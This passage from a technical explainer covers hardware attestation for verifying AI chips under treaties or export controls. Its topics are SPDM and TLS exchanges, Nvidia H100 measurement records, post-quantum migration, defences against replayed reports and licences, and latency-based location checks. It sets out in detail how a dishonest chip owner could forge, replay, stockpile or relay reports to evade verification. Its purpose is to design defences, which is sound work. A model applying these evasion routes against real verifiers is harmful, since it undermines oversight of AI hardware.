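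The channel matters if the verifier accepts further messages over the same connection. A verifier might check one signed report, then take a counter reading every minute without asking for a new signature. The owner's laptop could open the connection, fetch the signed report from the chip, forward it, and then send invented readings for the rest of the day.

To prevent this, the chip has to help create the keys that protect the connection. In a Diffie–Hellman key exchange, the chip chooses a random number a and sends gᵃ, and the verifier chooses b and sends gᵇ. Both can calculate

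S = gᵃᵇ,

but someone who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ has no practical way to do so. The two sides derive session keys from S, and the chip signs a hash of the exchange, c = H(gᵃ ‖ gᵇ). If the laptop had conducted the exchange instead, it would have had to send a different gᵃ, so the hash in the chip's signature would not match the connection.

The chip must calculate c from an exchange it carried out itself. If it accepted c from the host computer, the laptop could submit the hash of its own connection and get the chip to sign it. Even a correct c doesn't show where the chip is, since the owner can pass the encrypted messages unchanged to a chip in another country.

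The chip should sign the report before it is encrypted, so that the verifier can keep the decrypted report with its signature and show both to a court. If the chip signed the encrypted version instead, the court would also need a trustworthy way to confirm what the encrypted report contained.

### An SPDM exchange

Hardware makers have a standard for most of this, the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM). The industry body DMTF develops it, and it became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). One component, the Requester, asks the questions and the other, the Responder, answers them. *Benchmarking the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) for component authentication* (2023) describes the main messages. A full exchange can run like this:

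1. **Version.** The Requester asks which versions of SPDM the Responder supports. They continue only if they have one in common.
2. **Capabilities.** They tell each other which optional features they support, such as signed measurements or encrypted sessions.
3. **Algorithms.** The Requester lists the hash, signature and key-exchange algorithms it accepts, and the Responder chooses among them.
4. **Certificates.** The Requester asks for a hash of the Responder's certificate chain. If it doesn't already have that chain, it fetches and checks it.
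5. **Challenge.** The Requester sends a nonce, and the Responder signs it together with the earlier messages.
6. **Key exchange.** Each side sends a temporary public key, and the Responder signs the exchange. A final pair of messages confirms that both sides calculated the same secret.
7. **Measurements.** The Requester asks for some or all of the measurements with a new nonce, and the Responder returns them with a signature.

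The first three steps take place before the parties share any keys, so an owner could edit the messages. For example, the owner could delete the strong algorithms from the Requester's list so that the chip chose a weak one. The signature in step 5 exposes the change, because it covers the messages as the chip saw them. This protection fails if the owner can forge signatures made with the weak algorithm, so a verifier should refuse such algorithms.

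The Requester can prove its identity too. According to *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026), the recommended method since SPDM 1.2 has been to do this during the key exchange, before the session begins. A chip could then report only to an authorised verifier. Either side can also replace the session keys later. The new keys are derived from the old ones with a one-way function, so someone who steals the current keys cannot use them to read messages encrypted with earlier keys.

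A device can produce signed measurements without an encrypted session. Nvidia's documentation for its network cards lists the SPDM 1.1 commands for steps 1 to 5 and step 7, but none for key exchange. The cards hash with SHA-384 and sign with P-384, an elliptic curve that uses 384-bit numbers. The signatures make the reports hard to forge, but any machine that relays the reports can read them unless another protocol encrypts them.

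### A TLS connection to an outside verifier

Transport Layer Security (TLS), which protects web traffic, can carry a report across the internet. On the web, normally only the server proves its identity. In the location scheme from IAPS, the chip also presents a certificate that it received during manufacturing. With the current version, TLS 1.3, the connection works as follows:

1. The chip sends a random number and a temporary public key.
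2. The server returns its own random number and temporary key. Both sides calculate a shared secret and encrypt everything that follows.
3. The server sends its certificate, signs a hash of the exchange so far and asks for the chip's certificate.
4. The chip checks the server's signature, sends its own certificate and signs a hash that now includes the server's certificate.
5. Each side confirms with a MAC that it saw the same exchange as the other.
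6. The chip sends its report.

The chip's signature in step 4 covers both the temporary keys and the server's identity, so it ties the chip to this connection and this verifier. The temporary keys also protect old reports, because with TLS both sides delete them and they can't be recovered from the server's permanent key. If the chip instead encrypted every report directly to the verifier's permanent public key, anyone who later stole the private key could read every recorded report.

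This works only if the chip runs TLS itself. IAPS notes that most AI accelerators cannot, so a CPU would handle the protocol for them. IAPS wants the CPU to relay messages that the accelerator has signed, without being able to copy or remotely use the accelerator's credentials.

The CPU belongs to the owner, who can read the session keys from its memory. TLS still protects the connection from outsiders on the network, but the verifier can no longer assume that the data it receives came from the accelerator. Each report therefore needs the accelerator's own signature and a new nonce. A channel hash adds little, because the accelerator would have to get it from the CPU.

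A security module beside the accelerator could instead run the protocol itself, using TLS or SPDM. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists secure communication over any transport as one of the standard's goals. With SPDM, the outside verifier would be the Requester. With either protocol, the host computer would only relay encrypted messages.

### Nvidia's 64 measurement records

An H100 report has room for 64 measurement records. According to Gu and colleagues, each contains the type of measurement, its size and a hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration. A separate block identifies the driver and the video BIOS (VBIOS), the firmware stored on the GPU board. After checking the certificates and the signature, Nvidia's verifier proceeds as follows:

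1. It reads the driver and VBIOS versions from the report.
2. It downloads a file of reference values for each from Nvidia.
3. It checks the signature on each file through a certificate chain that ends at a root certificate the verifier has stored.
4. It combines the two files into one list of allowed values.
5. It compares the records in the report with the list, and rejects the GPU if any of them differ.

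In Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the verifier also confirms that the two files don't both set an active value for the same record, because it would then be unclear which value applied. It records whether secure boot and the GPU's debugging features are enabled.

The verifier downloads the reference file for whichever version is listed in the report, so an old driver with a known flaw can still match its own file. Nvidia could revoke the certificate used to sign that file, but a regulator would do better to keep its own list of acceptable versions.

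The regulator also relies on Nvidia to be honest about the reference values it signs. A match shows that the GPU runs firmware Nvidia has approved, but outsiders cannot inspect most of that firmware. For its network cards, Nvidia uses a root key, a key for each product family and a third key that signs the files of reference values. Treaty partners could have their engineers inspect the code before adding their own signature, and accept only files with both signatures.

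Gu and colleagues do not mention a compute counter or a location among the report's contents. A designer would have to add those fields and make sure they are filled in by firmware that the verifier can check.

### The link between host and GPU

Nvidia also uses SPDM to encrypt traffic inside the server, which is a separate job from sending a report to an outside verifier.

| | Host–GPU link | Report to an outside verifier |
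|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Nvidia's driver and the GPU | The chip, or a computer acting for it, and the verifier |
| Contents | Commands, data and model weights | Identity, measurements and counter readings |
| Whom encryption keeps out | The cloud company that runs the server | Outsiders on the network |
| Typical volume | Gigabytes per second | A few kilobytes per report |

The driver runs in a confidential virtual machine, a part of the server's memory that the processor encrypts so that the cloud company cannot read it. The driver and the GPU's system processor agree on a master secret S, and derive a separate key for each use:

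k = KDF(S, label),

where the label identifies the direction and type of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 such keys on an H100. The system processor has six, and so does the security processor SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction in ordinary programs and one for each direction in the operating system. Someone who obtained one of these keys could not calculate the others.

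Gu and colleagues then examined what an attacker who controlled the host could still see. They intercepted the commands between the driver and the system processor, identified 1,588 command types and dumped the shared memory that carries the messages. Nvidia had encrypted the contents of commands and replies but left most of the metadata readable, including sequence numbers, message counts and the pointers to the next message. An attacker could follow the progress of commands and might also reorder, repeat or drop them by changing the pointers.

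Transfer times also leaked information. In 4,394 memory transfers, the largest took noticeably longer than the small ones, so an observer could estimate a transfer's size without decrypting it. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the metadata and making transfer times more uniform.

These leaks matter to a cloud customer, but they don't let anyone forge an attestation report, which the GPU signs separately. For a verifier, a more basic limitation is that the owner of an AI chip may run both the server and the virtual machine. The owner would then hold the session keys, so encrypting the link would hide nothing from them.

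Reports sent over the internet also leak metadata. An outsider who can't decrypt them can still see when a data centre contacts the verifier, how often and with how much data. The number of connections might reveal how many chips the site has, and a burst of connections might reveal that it has just restarted. The owner can hide most of this by padding every report to the same length and sending them all through one connection on a fixed schedule.

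Encrypting a daily report would add practically no overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured the effect of Nvidia's full protection on these GPUs, the generation after Hopper. The protection slowed well-configured AI inference by about 1 to 3 percent and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 percent, mainly because the GPUs had to encrypt traffic between them. Preparing the cipher for small transfers to and from the host took only 3 to 6 microseconds.

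### Letting the owner read the report

If a chip encrypts its report so that only the verifier can read it, the owner cannot tell what the chip is sending. A chip with hidden functions could send the owner's trade secrets to a rival government along with its measurements. An AI company or a defence ministry would have good reason to refuse such a chip, even if the verifier was honest.

Limiting the size of reports only partly prevents leaks. If 100,000 chips each sent four kilobytes a day, they would send 400 megabytes a day in total. At that rate, a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take almost seven years to leak. But a single report could hold a 32-byte encryption key or a short description of an important training technique.

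The simplest compromise is for the chip to sign the report and the owner to encrypt it. The chip sends the signed, unencrypted report to a gateway computer that the owner runs. The owner inspects the report, and the gateway sends it to the verifier over TLS, which keeps outsiders from reading it. Any change the owner made to the report would invalidate the signature. This fits IAPS's proposal, in which the CPU relays messages that the accelerator has signed.

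The owner could still block a report it disliked. This usually gains it little, since the verifier can treat a missing report as a reason to investigate. But if a sensor detected that someone had drilled into the chip's enclosure, an owner who saw the alarm in the report could cut the connection and claim a network fault. If the chip encrypted its reports and made them all the same length, the owner could not tell which one contained the alarm.

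Delayed disclosure would keep that advantage. The chip encrypts each report with a new key, sends the owner a hash of the key, and reveals the key a day later. The owner can then read what the chip sent. The hash is necessary because, with AES-GCM, a dishonest chip can prepare one encrypted message that opens to different contents under different keys. The manufacturer would risk being caught with every leak, although the owner would discover it only afterward.

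The owner can catch a leak before it happens by inspecting reports at random. The chip prepares an encrypted report, and the owner then decides whether to send it or have the chip open it. After opening a report, the chip prepares a new one to replace it. If the owner opens 10 percent of reports at random, a chip that hides secrets in every report has less than a 1 percent chance of getting through 44 of them undetected, since 0.9⁴⁴ is about 0.0097. Random inspection would probably miss a chip that leaks only once.

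Malicious firmware could hide a message in a report's signature even if the report itself is readable. Each elliptic-curve signature normally uses a fresh random number, which the firmware could replace with secret data. With P-384, a manufacturer that had secretly kept the chip's private key could recover up to 48 bytes from each signature. Some older forms of RSA prevent this because each message has only one valid signature, but most newer signature schemes allow many.

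A challenge could also carry a hidden command to the chip, since an owner cannot distinguish a random nonce from an encrypted command. The gateway could replace the verifier's nonce N with the hash H(N ‖ r), where r is a random number that the owner chooses, and send r to the verifier along with the answer. The hash would destroy any command hidden in N. The chip's answer would still be fresh, because the owner could not have known N in advance.

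Signing messages in the chip and encrypting them at the gateway seems the best starting point for AI verification. An owner can normally find out what firmware its chips run and how much computing they do, so a routine report contains little that must be hidden from the owner. Tamper alarms could use delayed disclosure, provided every chip sends an encrypted message of the same length at the same times, whether or not it has an alarm to report.

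### Weaknesses in current algorithms

On 2 December 2026, US security agencies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". However, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, but the companies did not name the affected algorithms.

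Cryptographers have tried to work out which ones they are. The NSA told operators to look for elliptic curves other than P-384 and the larger P-521, and allowed P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA for root keys in updated systems. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA of at least 3,072 bits. In a post collected in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, who heads the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected.

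Hurst raises a good objection, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The P-384 signatures on Nvidia's network cards will be safe to use for a while longer if Valsorda is right, but they may not be if Prince's advice is closer to the truth.

A practical attack on the signature algorithm would be worse for attestation than breaking open a chip. An owner knows its chips' public keys, because the chips send them in their certificates, so it could calculate the private keys on an ordinary computer and sign false reports for its whole fleet without touching the hardware. Old reports would also stop being reliable evidence, since anyone could forge one with an earlier date. A verifier could guard against this backdating by putting a hash of every report in a public log now, to prove later that the report existed before the attack.

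Valsorda and Hurst both recommend replacing key exchange first, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it later. Attestation systems should probably replace signatures first. Which firmware a chip ran in 2026 will matter to few people in ten years, unless the chip was at a secret site, but a forged report could deceive a verifier immediately.

### Moving to post-quantum algorithms

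CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for national security systems, includes ML-DSA-87 for signatures and ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys (Stern, 2026). It also keeps AES-256 and SHA-384, so the symmetric encryption and the measurements in a report can stay as they are.

Both new algorithms depend on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on such problems, including one on a quantum attack that its Claude model had found. Cornelißen (2026), in *KI und Kryptografie*, explains that the attack exploits the extra algebraic structure that makes the two algorithms efficient. A review group of 21 cryptographers agreed with Anthropic that the attack does not break either algorithm. The attack would need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, according to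 Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, and the other three papers support the security of lattice methods.

Even so, Anthropic said its results lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. A chip that must produce trustworthy attestations for ten years could include a second signature algorithm as a backup. NIST's SLH-DSA is a natural candidate because it relies only on hash functions, though its smallest signature is 7,856 bytes.

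Standards bodies have already added support for post-quantum algorithms. DMTF designed SPDM 1.4 to support ML-DSA, ML-KEM and SLH-DSA. The Trusted Computing Group has added ML-DSA and ML-KEM to its specification for security modules, as Milburn (2026) reported in *New TPM 2.0 specification aims to enhance security against quantum threats*. Hardware takes longer to adopt new standards, and Nvidia's documentation for its network cards still describes SPDM 1.1.

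Post-quantum keys and signatures also make attestation messages larger. An ML-DSA-87 public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature takes 4,627. A chain of five certificates and a signed report would therefore need about 41 kilobytes for keys and signatures, compared with about one kilobyte for P-384. That much data is easy to send over the internet, especially if the verifier stores the certificates, but it may strain a small security processor with little memory.

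Existing chips are the hardest to upgrade. Hurst suggests asking hardware vendors how a customer can change the algorithm a device uses to check its firmware, since this may require replacing the board. An AI chip's identity key poses a similar problem because, under DICE, only the root of trust can derive it. If the manufacturer fixed the root of trust in silicon, no update can make it derive an ML-DSA identity key. Later firmware could derive an ML-DSA key from the secret it receives, but that key would change with every update, and the old elliptic-curve key would have to certify it each time.

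A verifier could avoid this dependence by registering the new keys itself. It would have to do so before a practical attack on the old signatures existed, because after that a laptop could request registration under any chip's name. If the verifier were too late, inspectors would have to connect to each chip directly. They would also have to repeat the registration after every firmware update that changed the key.

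New chips could sign each report with both an old and a new algorithm during the changeover. A forger would then have to break both algorithms if the verifier requires both signatures, but only the weaker one if the verifier accepts either. Similarly, Hurst points out that software that has installed a new root certificate remains exposed for as long as it also trusts the old one.

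## How a verifier rejects replayed responses

A chip's signature stays valid as long as its algorithm is secure, so a replayed response passes the signature check. To reject it, the verifier needs proof that each response is new. A nonce, a counter that only rises, or a trusted clock can provide that proof, but each depends on different information staying intact.

| Method | The chip must keep | The verifier must keep | If someone erases or rewinds it |
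|---|---|---|---|
| Nonce | Nothing | Each nonce, until the answer arrives or time runs out | An erased nonce only means a new challenge. A verifier restored from an old copy may send old nonces again. |
| Counter | Its latest number, even without power | The highest number accepted from each chip | A rewound chip reuses numbers, so the verifier rejects its honest answers. A rewound verifier accepts old answers. |
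| Clock | The correct time, even without power | The correct time | If the chip's clock runs ahead, the owner can prepare answers for later. If the verifier's clock runs behind, old answers look new. |

### Choosing a nonce that nobody can guess

The verifier should delete each nonce after use and set a deadline for the answer. Without a deadline, an owner could have the chip sign the nonce in March under approved firmware, alter the firmware, and deliver the answer in June.

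If a verifier picks n random nonces of b bits each, the chance that any two match is approximately

n² / 2ᵇ⁺¹.

Checking 100,000 chips every day for 27 years takes about a billion challenges. If each challenge uses a 256-bit nonce, the chance that any two nonces match is about 10¹⁸ / 2²⁵⁷, or 4 × 10⁻⁶⁰.

A short nonce does not prevent replay because the owner can collect the answers in advance. The owner's host computer delivers the challenges, so it can also send challenges of its own. If the chip takes 5 milliseconds to sign, it can answer all 65,536 possible 16-bit nonces in five and a half minutes. The owner saves the answers, alters the firmware, and looks up the right answer whenever a challenge arrives. Collecting answers for every 32-bit nonce would take about eight months, which is within a chip's working life.

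A long nonce doesn't help if the owner can predict it. If the verifier used the date, padded to 256 bits, the owner could have the chip sign every date in the coming year in about two seconds. In 2012, researchers at the University of Cambridge reported a similar weakness in bank cards. Some cash machines used counters or other predictable numbers as nonces, so a criminal with brief access to a card could collect answers to use later. The seeds for hardware fingerprints have to stay secret for the same reason.

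The owner must not choose the nonce either. When a user asks Intel's attestation service to check an Nvidia GPU without the CPU, Intel's Python client generates the nonce (Intel, 2026). That is reasonable for a cloud customer checking a rented GPU. In AI verification, however, the client would run on the owner's computer, and the owner could supply a nonce it already had a response to. The software would still record a match, because the check in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* only compares the nonce in the report with the one given to the GPU.

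A nonce shows when the chip signed the report, but the measurements inside may be older. Birkholz and colleagues suggest that the chip also report how long before signing it took them. The verifier adds this to the time since it sent the nonce:

time since the nonce + age of the measurement < limit.

If the verifier limited the age of measurements to one hour, it would reject a three-week-old measurement even if the response arrived in two seconds. The chip needs only a reliable timer for this and doesn't have to keep track of the date.

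Birkholz and colleagues describe a way to avoid storing separate nonces for large fleets. A central server periodically broadcasts a new value, called an epoch ID, to the chips and the verifier, and each chip includes the latest one in its reports. However, an owner can reuse a report until the next broadcast, and anyone who delays the broadcast to the verifier can make old reports look current. The method also saves little storage for AI hardware, because 100,000 nonces of 32 bytes take up only 3.2 megabytes. Separate nonces therefore seem the better choice.

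### Counters that survive a power cut

With a counter, the chip numbers its reports, and the verifier rejects any number that is not higher than the last one it accepted from that chip. The verifier doesn't have to send a challenge, which suits a site that allows only outgoing messages. But a counter doesn't show when the chip produced a report. An owner could have the chip produce reports 501 to 600 today, alter the firmware, and then submit one of those reports a day for the next 100 days.

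The chip's counter also must keep its value without power, and the owner can cut the power at any moment. O'Gara and colleagues discuss several ways to store it. Flash memory keeps data without power but wears out with repeated writes. A cell that survives 100,000 writes would last about 28 hours at one write per second. The chip could instead save the count once an hour and use a capacitor to power one last save if the supply fails.

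Without a capacitor, the chip could round the count up each time it starts. For example, if it saves every thousandth number and the power fails at 5,437, the last saved number is 5,000, so the chip restarts at 6,000. It skips some numbers but never repeats one. For a count that rarely changes, the chip could irreversibly burn one fuse for each step.

The encrypted channel between an Nvidia GPU and its driver uses counters that need no permanent storage. Its cipher combines the key with an initialization vector (IV), a number that must be different for every message under the same key. According to Gu and colleagues, each channel has one IV for each direction and increases it after every message. If an attacker on the host records message 7 and resends it, the GPU checks it with the IV for message 8, so the authentication tag doesn't match and the GPU rejects the message.

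A reset erases these counts, but the driver and the GPU then agree on new keys, so replayed old messages still fail. Restarting the count under the same key would be worse than allowing a replay, because encrypting two messages with the same key and IV can reveal information about their contents and help an attacker forge others.

The IVs protect only encrypted messages. SEC2, one of the GPU's security processors, can decrypt but not encrypt, so the signals it sends when it finishes a task lack this protection. Gu and colleagues found that an attacker on the host could tamper with the signals confirming that the GPU had erased its memory.

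### Licences that work only once

A counter inside the chip can also protect it from replayed messages. The chip licences that O'Gara and colleagues describe, following a 2024 scheme by Petrie, are an example. Besides the chip's ID, each licence carries the provider's signature, an allowance of computing, and a number that rises with every new licence. Suppose that chip 41 has just used licence 7, and its owner tries four others:

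- Licence 6 for chip 41 fails because its number is too low.
- A second copy of licence 7 for chip 41 fails because the chip has already used that number.
- Licence 8 for chip 42 fails because it has the wrong device ID.
- Licence 8 for chip 41 works if the signature is valid, and the chip records 8 as its latest number.

As O'Gara and colleagues word it, the rule rejects only licence numbers lower than the last one. A chip that followed it literally would accept licence 7 repeatedly, so the chip must also reject a number equal to the last one.

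The chip should save the new number before it unlocks any computing. If it unlocked computing first, the owner could cut the power before the chip saved the number, then reuse the licence. The chip also has to save how much of the allowance remains, so that a restart doesn't restore the full amount.

An owner who rewound the counter from 8 to 5 could reuse licences 6, 7 and 8. Fuses would prevent this, and weekly licences for five years would need only about 260 of them.

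However, a counter doesn't prevent stockpiling. An owner could collect a year's licences, withdraw from a treaty, and then use them in order. O'Gara and colleagues suggest giving the chip a real-time clock so that unused licences expire. The chip could also generate a nonce and accept only a licence that contains it. If the chip kept only one nonce at a time, the owner could not collect licences in advance. The scheme would then depend on the chip's random number generator, because an owner who could make the generator repeat a nonce could reuse the matching licence.

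### Trusted clocks and a recorded answer

A chip with a clock can sign the current time along with its report. The verifier accepts the report if it is recent enough, allowing for the difference between its own clock and the chip's. Many secure processing environments have no clock of their own and cannot trust the one outside, as Birkholz and colleagues point out, and in an AI server the outside clock belongs to the owner.

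An owner would want to set the clock forward to prepare reports in advance, or slow it down to keep a licence from expiring. O'Gara and colleagues warn that changes in the chip's environment or power supply might alter the clock's speed. They suggest correcting for temperature and pressure, and perhaps deleting the chip's keys if the sensors detect an anomaly.

If the chip's secure clock shows the wrong time, the verifier can measure the error in one exchange with a nonce and then rely on timestamps. It would need to repeat the exchange occasionally, since an ordinary quartz clock can drift by a second or two a day.

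Some replays can succeed even with perfect clocks. Suppose a chip running approved firmware sends an answer at 09:00 containing the time and the nonce N₁. The owner records the answer, alters the firmware at 09:01, and sends the recording twice more. One verifier checks only the nonce, and another checks only that the timestamp is less than five minutes old.

| Time | Answer sent | Verifier that checks the nonce | Verifier that checks the timestamp |
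|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Original | Accepts, because it sent N₁ | Accepts |
| 09:03 | Recording | Rejects, because it has now sent N₂ | Accepts, because the answer is three minutes old |
| 09:06 | Recording | Rejects, because it has now sent N₃ | Rejects, because the answer is six minutes old |

The verifier that relies on timestamps could catch the copy at 09:03 by requiring each timestamp to be later than the last one it accepted. The timestamp would then also serve as a counter.

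### Tokens that outlive the check

A verification service can check a chip correctly and still leave others with outdated information. Intel's service issues a token, a signed statement of the result that other parties can accept without repeating the check. Intel's sample token is valid for 300 seconds. If the owner alters the firmware one second after the check, the token remains valid for almost five more minutes.

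A connection can last much longer than the token that opened it. For example, an inspector's computer might accept a five-minute token and then take counter readings over the same connection for a week. Birkholz and colleagues warn against relying on a result after it expires, so the computer should compare the time of each reading with the token's expiry time and request a new check if the token has expired.

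Certificates can extend the problem to months or years, because an authority may ask a device for attestation before certifying its key. The draft internet standard *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Certificate Management Protocols* (Tschofenig, Brockhaus and colleagues, 2026) describes how to supply a nonce for such a request. The nonce shows that the evidence was new when the device applied for the certificate, but the device's firmware may change long before the certificate expires.

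Very short time limits also cause failures. Intel warns that a nonce may expire before the check finishes if Nvidia's service is slow, and recommends that client software retry. Each attempt should use a new nonce, and a regulator should not treat one expired nonce as a sign of cheating.

### Chips that spend weeks offline

A chip may have no connection for weeks, for example in transit or at an isolated military site. When it reconnects, an answer to a nonce can show which firmware it is running now, but not which firmware it ran the week before. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2018), in *Remote Attestation via Self-Measurement*, address this problem for small embedded devices:

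1. At scheduled times, protected code hashes the device's memory.
2. The device stores the time t, the hash h and the tag MAC(K, t ‖ h).
3. The verifier later collects the records, checks the tags and looks for gaps.

The records don't need secure storage, because other software on the device can't read K. Malware can delete a record but can't forge a replacement, so a deletion leaves a gap in the records.

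A protected part of an AI chip could make similar records of the firmware and sign them. An hourly record with an 8-byte timestamp, a 48-byte hash and a 96-byte signature would take 152 bytes, so four weeks of records would fit in about 100 kilobytes. With only that much space, the chip would start overwriting the oldest records after four weeks.

Hourly records could still miss altered firmware that ran for 50 minutes between two records. Carpent and colleagues suggest using the secret key to generate irregular intervals so that malware cannot predict the next measurement, which would also prevent an owner from predicting it.

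The method also needs a clock that the owner can't reset. Carpent and colleagues describe how malware could otherwise hide a bad record, and an owner could do the same:

1. The owner loads altered firmware at 09:10, and the chip records it at 10:00.
2. The owner deletes the record, restores the approved firmware and sets the clock back to 09:10.
3. Fifty minutes later, the clock shows 10:00 again, and the chip makes a clean record.
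4. The owner corrects the clock and reloads the altered firmware.

If the chip also numbered its records with a permanent counter, the verifier would notice that the deleted record's number was missing.

Honest owners also leave gaps in the record when they switch chips off. Carpent and colleagues suggest that a verifier could tolerate a limited number of missing measurements in a row, but a dishonest owner could use that allowance to run unapproved firmware. A tamper-resistant compute counter would provide better evidence. If its value is the same before and after a gap, the chip did none of the work the counter measures during that gap. The verifier should also request a new report with a nonce when it collects the records, since the latest record could be an hour old.

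### Fresh answers from the wrong place

A new response doesn't show where the chip is, because the owner could relay the challenge to a genuine chip in another country. A one-minute deadline would not prevent this, because a signal in a direct optical fibre can travel to the far side of the world and back in about 200 milliseconds.

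## How a verifier detects responses relayed from another place

Suppose the registry lists a chip in Singapore, but the owner has shipped it to Shanghai and left an ordinary server at the declared site to relay the verifier's challenges. The answers are fresh and correctly signed, so only the delay is unusual. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, and a signal in optical fibre needs at least 38 milliseconds for the round trip.

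A verifier can use such delays to calculate the maximum distance to a chip. It needs a landmark server, at a known location, to send the challenge and time the answer. IAPS considers this more secure than satellite navigation, because researchers have built equipment for about $200 that fakes GPS signals. GPS signals also often don't reach inside data centres. A chip's internet address is weak evidence of its location too, since the owner can send its traffic through a proxy in another country.

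### From delay to distance

Let d be the distance from the landmark to the chip, v the speed of the signal, p the time the chip takes to process the challenge, and T the round-trip time that the landmark measures. The signal has to cover at least d in each direction, so

T ≥ 2d / v + p.

The landmark doesn't know p exactly, but it may know the shortest possible processing time, p₀. Replacing p with p₀ and rearranging gives an upper limit on the distance:

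d ≤ v (T − p₀) / 2.

IAPS takes the signal speed v to be about 200 kilometres per millisecond in fibre, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. If an answer arrives 9 milliseconds after the landmark sends its request, and the chip needs at least 3 milliseconds to process the request, the signal travelled for at most 6 milliseconds, or 3 each way. The chip is therefore no more than 600 kilometres from the landmark.

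The limit holds even if the signal takes a longer route in one direction than in the other, because neither route can be shorter than d. It relies only on the landmark's clock, so changing the chip's clock doesn't help the owner. The nonce has to be unpredictable, because otherwise the owner's server could send the answer before the challenge arrived and make T as short as the owner liked.

### What an uncertain signing time costs

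Suppose the chip in this example takes between 3 and 5 milliseconds to sign. The verifier cannot tell how long signing took, so it has to assume 3 milliseconds and allow for a distance of up to 600 kilometres. If signing took 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away, so the 2-millisecond uncertainty adds 200 kilometres to the limit. Subtracting the average of 4 milliseconds would be a mistake, because a chip that signed in 3 could then be 100 kilometres outside the calculated limit.

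p₀ should be the shortest signing time the owner could achieve, which may be shorter than any the manufacturer measured. An owner who overclocked the chip and cut its signing time from 3 milliseconds to 1 could move the chip 200 kilometres farther away without detection. The safest choice is to subtract nothing, which in this example would raise the limit from 600 to 900 kilometres. The problem is far worse for a fingerprinting program that runs for seconds, like Tee and Happel's.

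A better solution is to move the signature out of the timed part of the exchange. In 1993 the cryptographers Stefan Brands and David Chaum published the first distance-bounding protocols, which do this. A simplified version for an AI chip would work as follows:

1. The chip generates a secret random number r, as long as the nonce.
2. The landmark sends the nonce N and starts its timer.
3. The chip immediately returns N ⊕ r, and the landmark stops the timer.
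4. The chip signs N and its answer together, and sends the signature with no strict deadline.

A server near the landmark could reply quickly, but it doesn't have r, so it would have to guess the answer in step 3. The chip's signature would then cover a different answer, and the check would fail. The chip must use a new r every time, or the owner could learn r from an earlier exchange.

*D-GATE* (2023), a system for restricting where a company's data may be processed, similarly separates attestation from timing. The processor first attests and sets up an encrypted session. The two sides then exchange short messages repeatedly and keep the lowest delay. Once the chip and the landmark share a session key, each timed answer needs only a MAC. If the time to compute the MAC varies by 10 microseconds, the distance estimate becomes one kilometre less certain.

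### A landmark in Osaka

IAPS illustrates the method with an imaginary Japanese company that buys a controlled chip. The company either installs the chip in Tokyo or resells it to a restricted Chinese company, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark is in Osaka, and the delays come from measurements between real data centres. The last column below adds the limit for a signal travelling at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond.

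| Chip's true location | One-way time to Osaka | Limit at fibre speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km | 1,400 km |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km | 7,272 km |

Tokyo is about 400 kilometres from Osaka, so the first limit of 933 kilometres is more than twice the true distance. It is still useful, because a circle of that radius around Osaka stops just short of China's north-eastern border. The circle includes part of North Korea, but IAPS thinks a chip there would be extremely unlikely to reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds.

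The second circle covers most of China and all of Japan, so the delay doesn't prove that the chip is in China. A chip in Tokyo with a very slow connection could produce the same delay. The verifier can only conclude that it has no evidence the chip is in a permitted country, then investigate.

Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre. If owners might have such links, IAPS suggests using the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. But the circle for the Tokyo chip would then extend into north-eastern China, so an honest owner would fail the test unless the verifier set up a closer landmark.

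In general, measurements from a landmark can rule out a chip being in forbidden territory only if the nearest such territory is farther from the landmark than the calculated limit. This condition is easy to meet in Australia but difficult near some borders. Seoul is about 40 kilometres from North Korea, so a landmark there would need an answer within 0.4 milliseconds at fibre speed, and signing alone could take longer.

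### Adding delay and removing it

An owner can delay a chip's response but can't make a signal travel faster than light. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) therefore describes round-trip time as one-sided evidence. A short round trip shows that the chip is near the landmark, but a long one could also come from a nearby chip whose response was delayed.

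Whether an owner benefits from adding delay depends on the verifier's rule. IAPS gives the example of a chip that should be in Gdańsk, Poland, but is actually in Kaliningrad, a Russian exclave about 100 kilometres away. If the verifier accepts any answer consistent with Gdańsk, the owner can add delay until the area of possible locations includes both cities, and the chip passes. If the verifier instead requires proof that the chip is outside Russia, extra delay only makes that harder to prove. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) adds that heavy delays would produce a suspiciously wide area, perhaps covering the whole globe.

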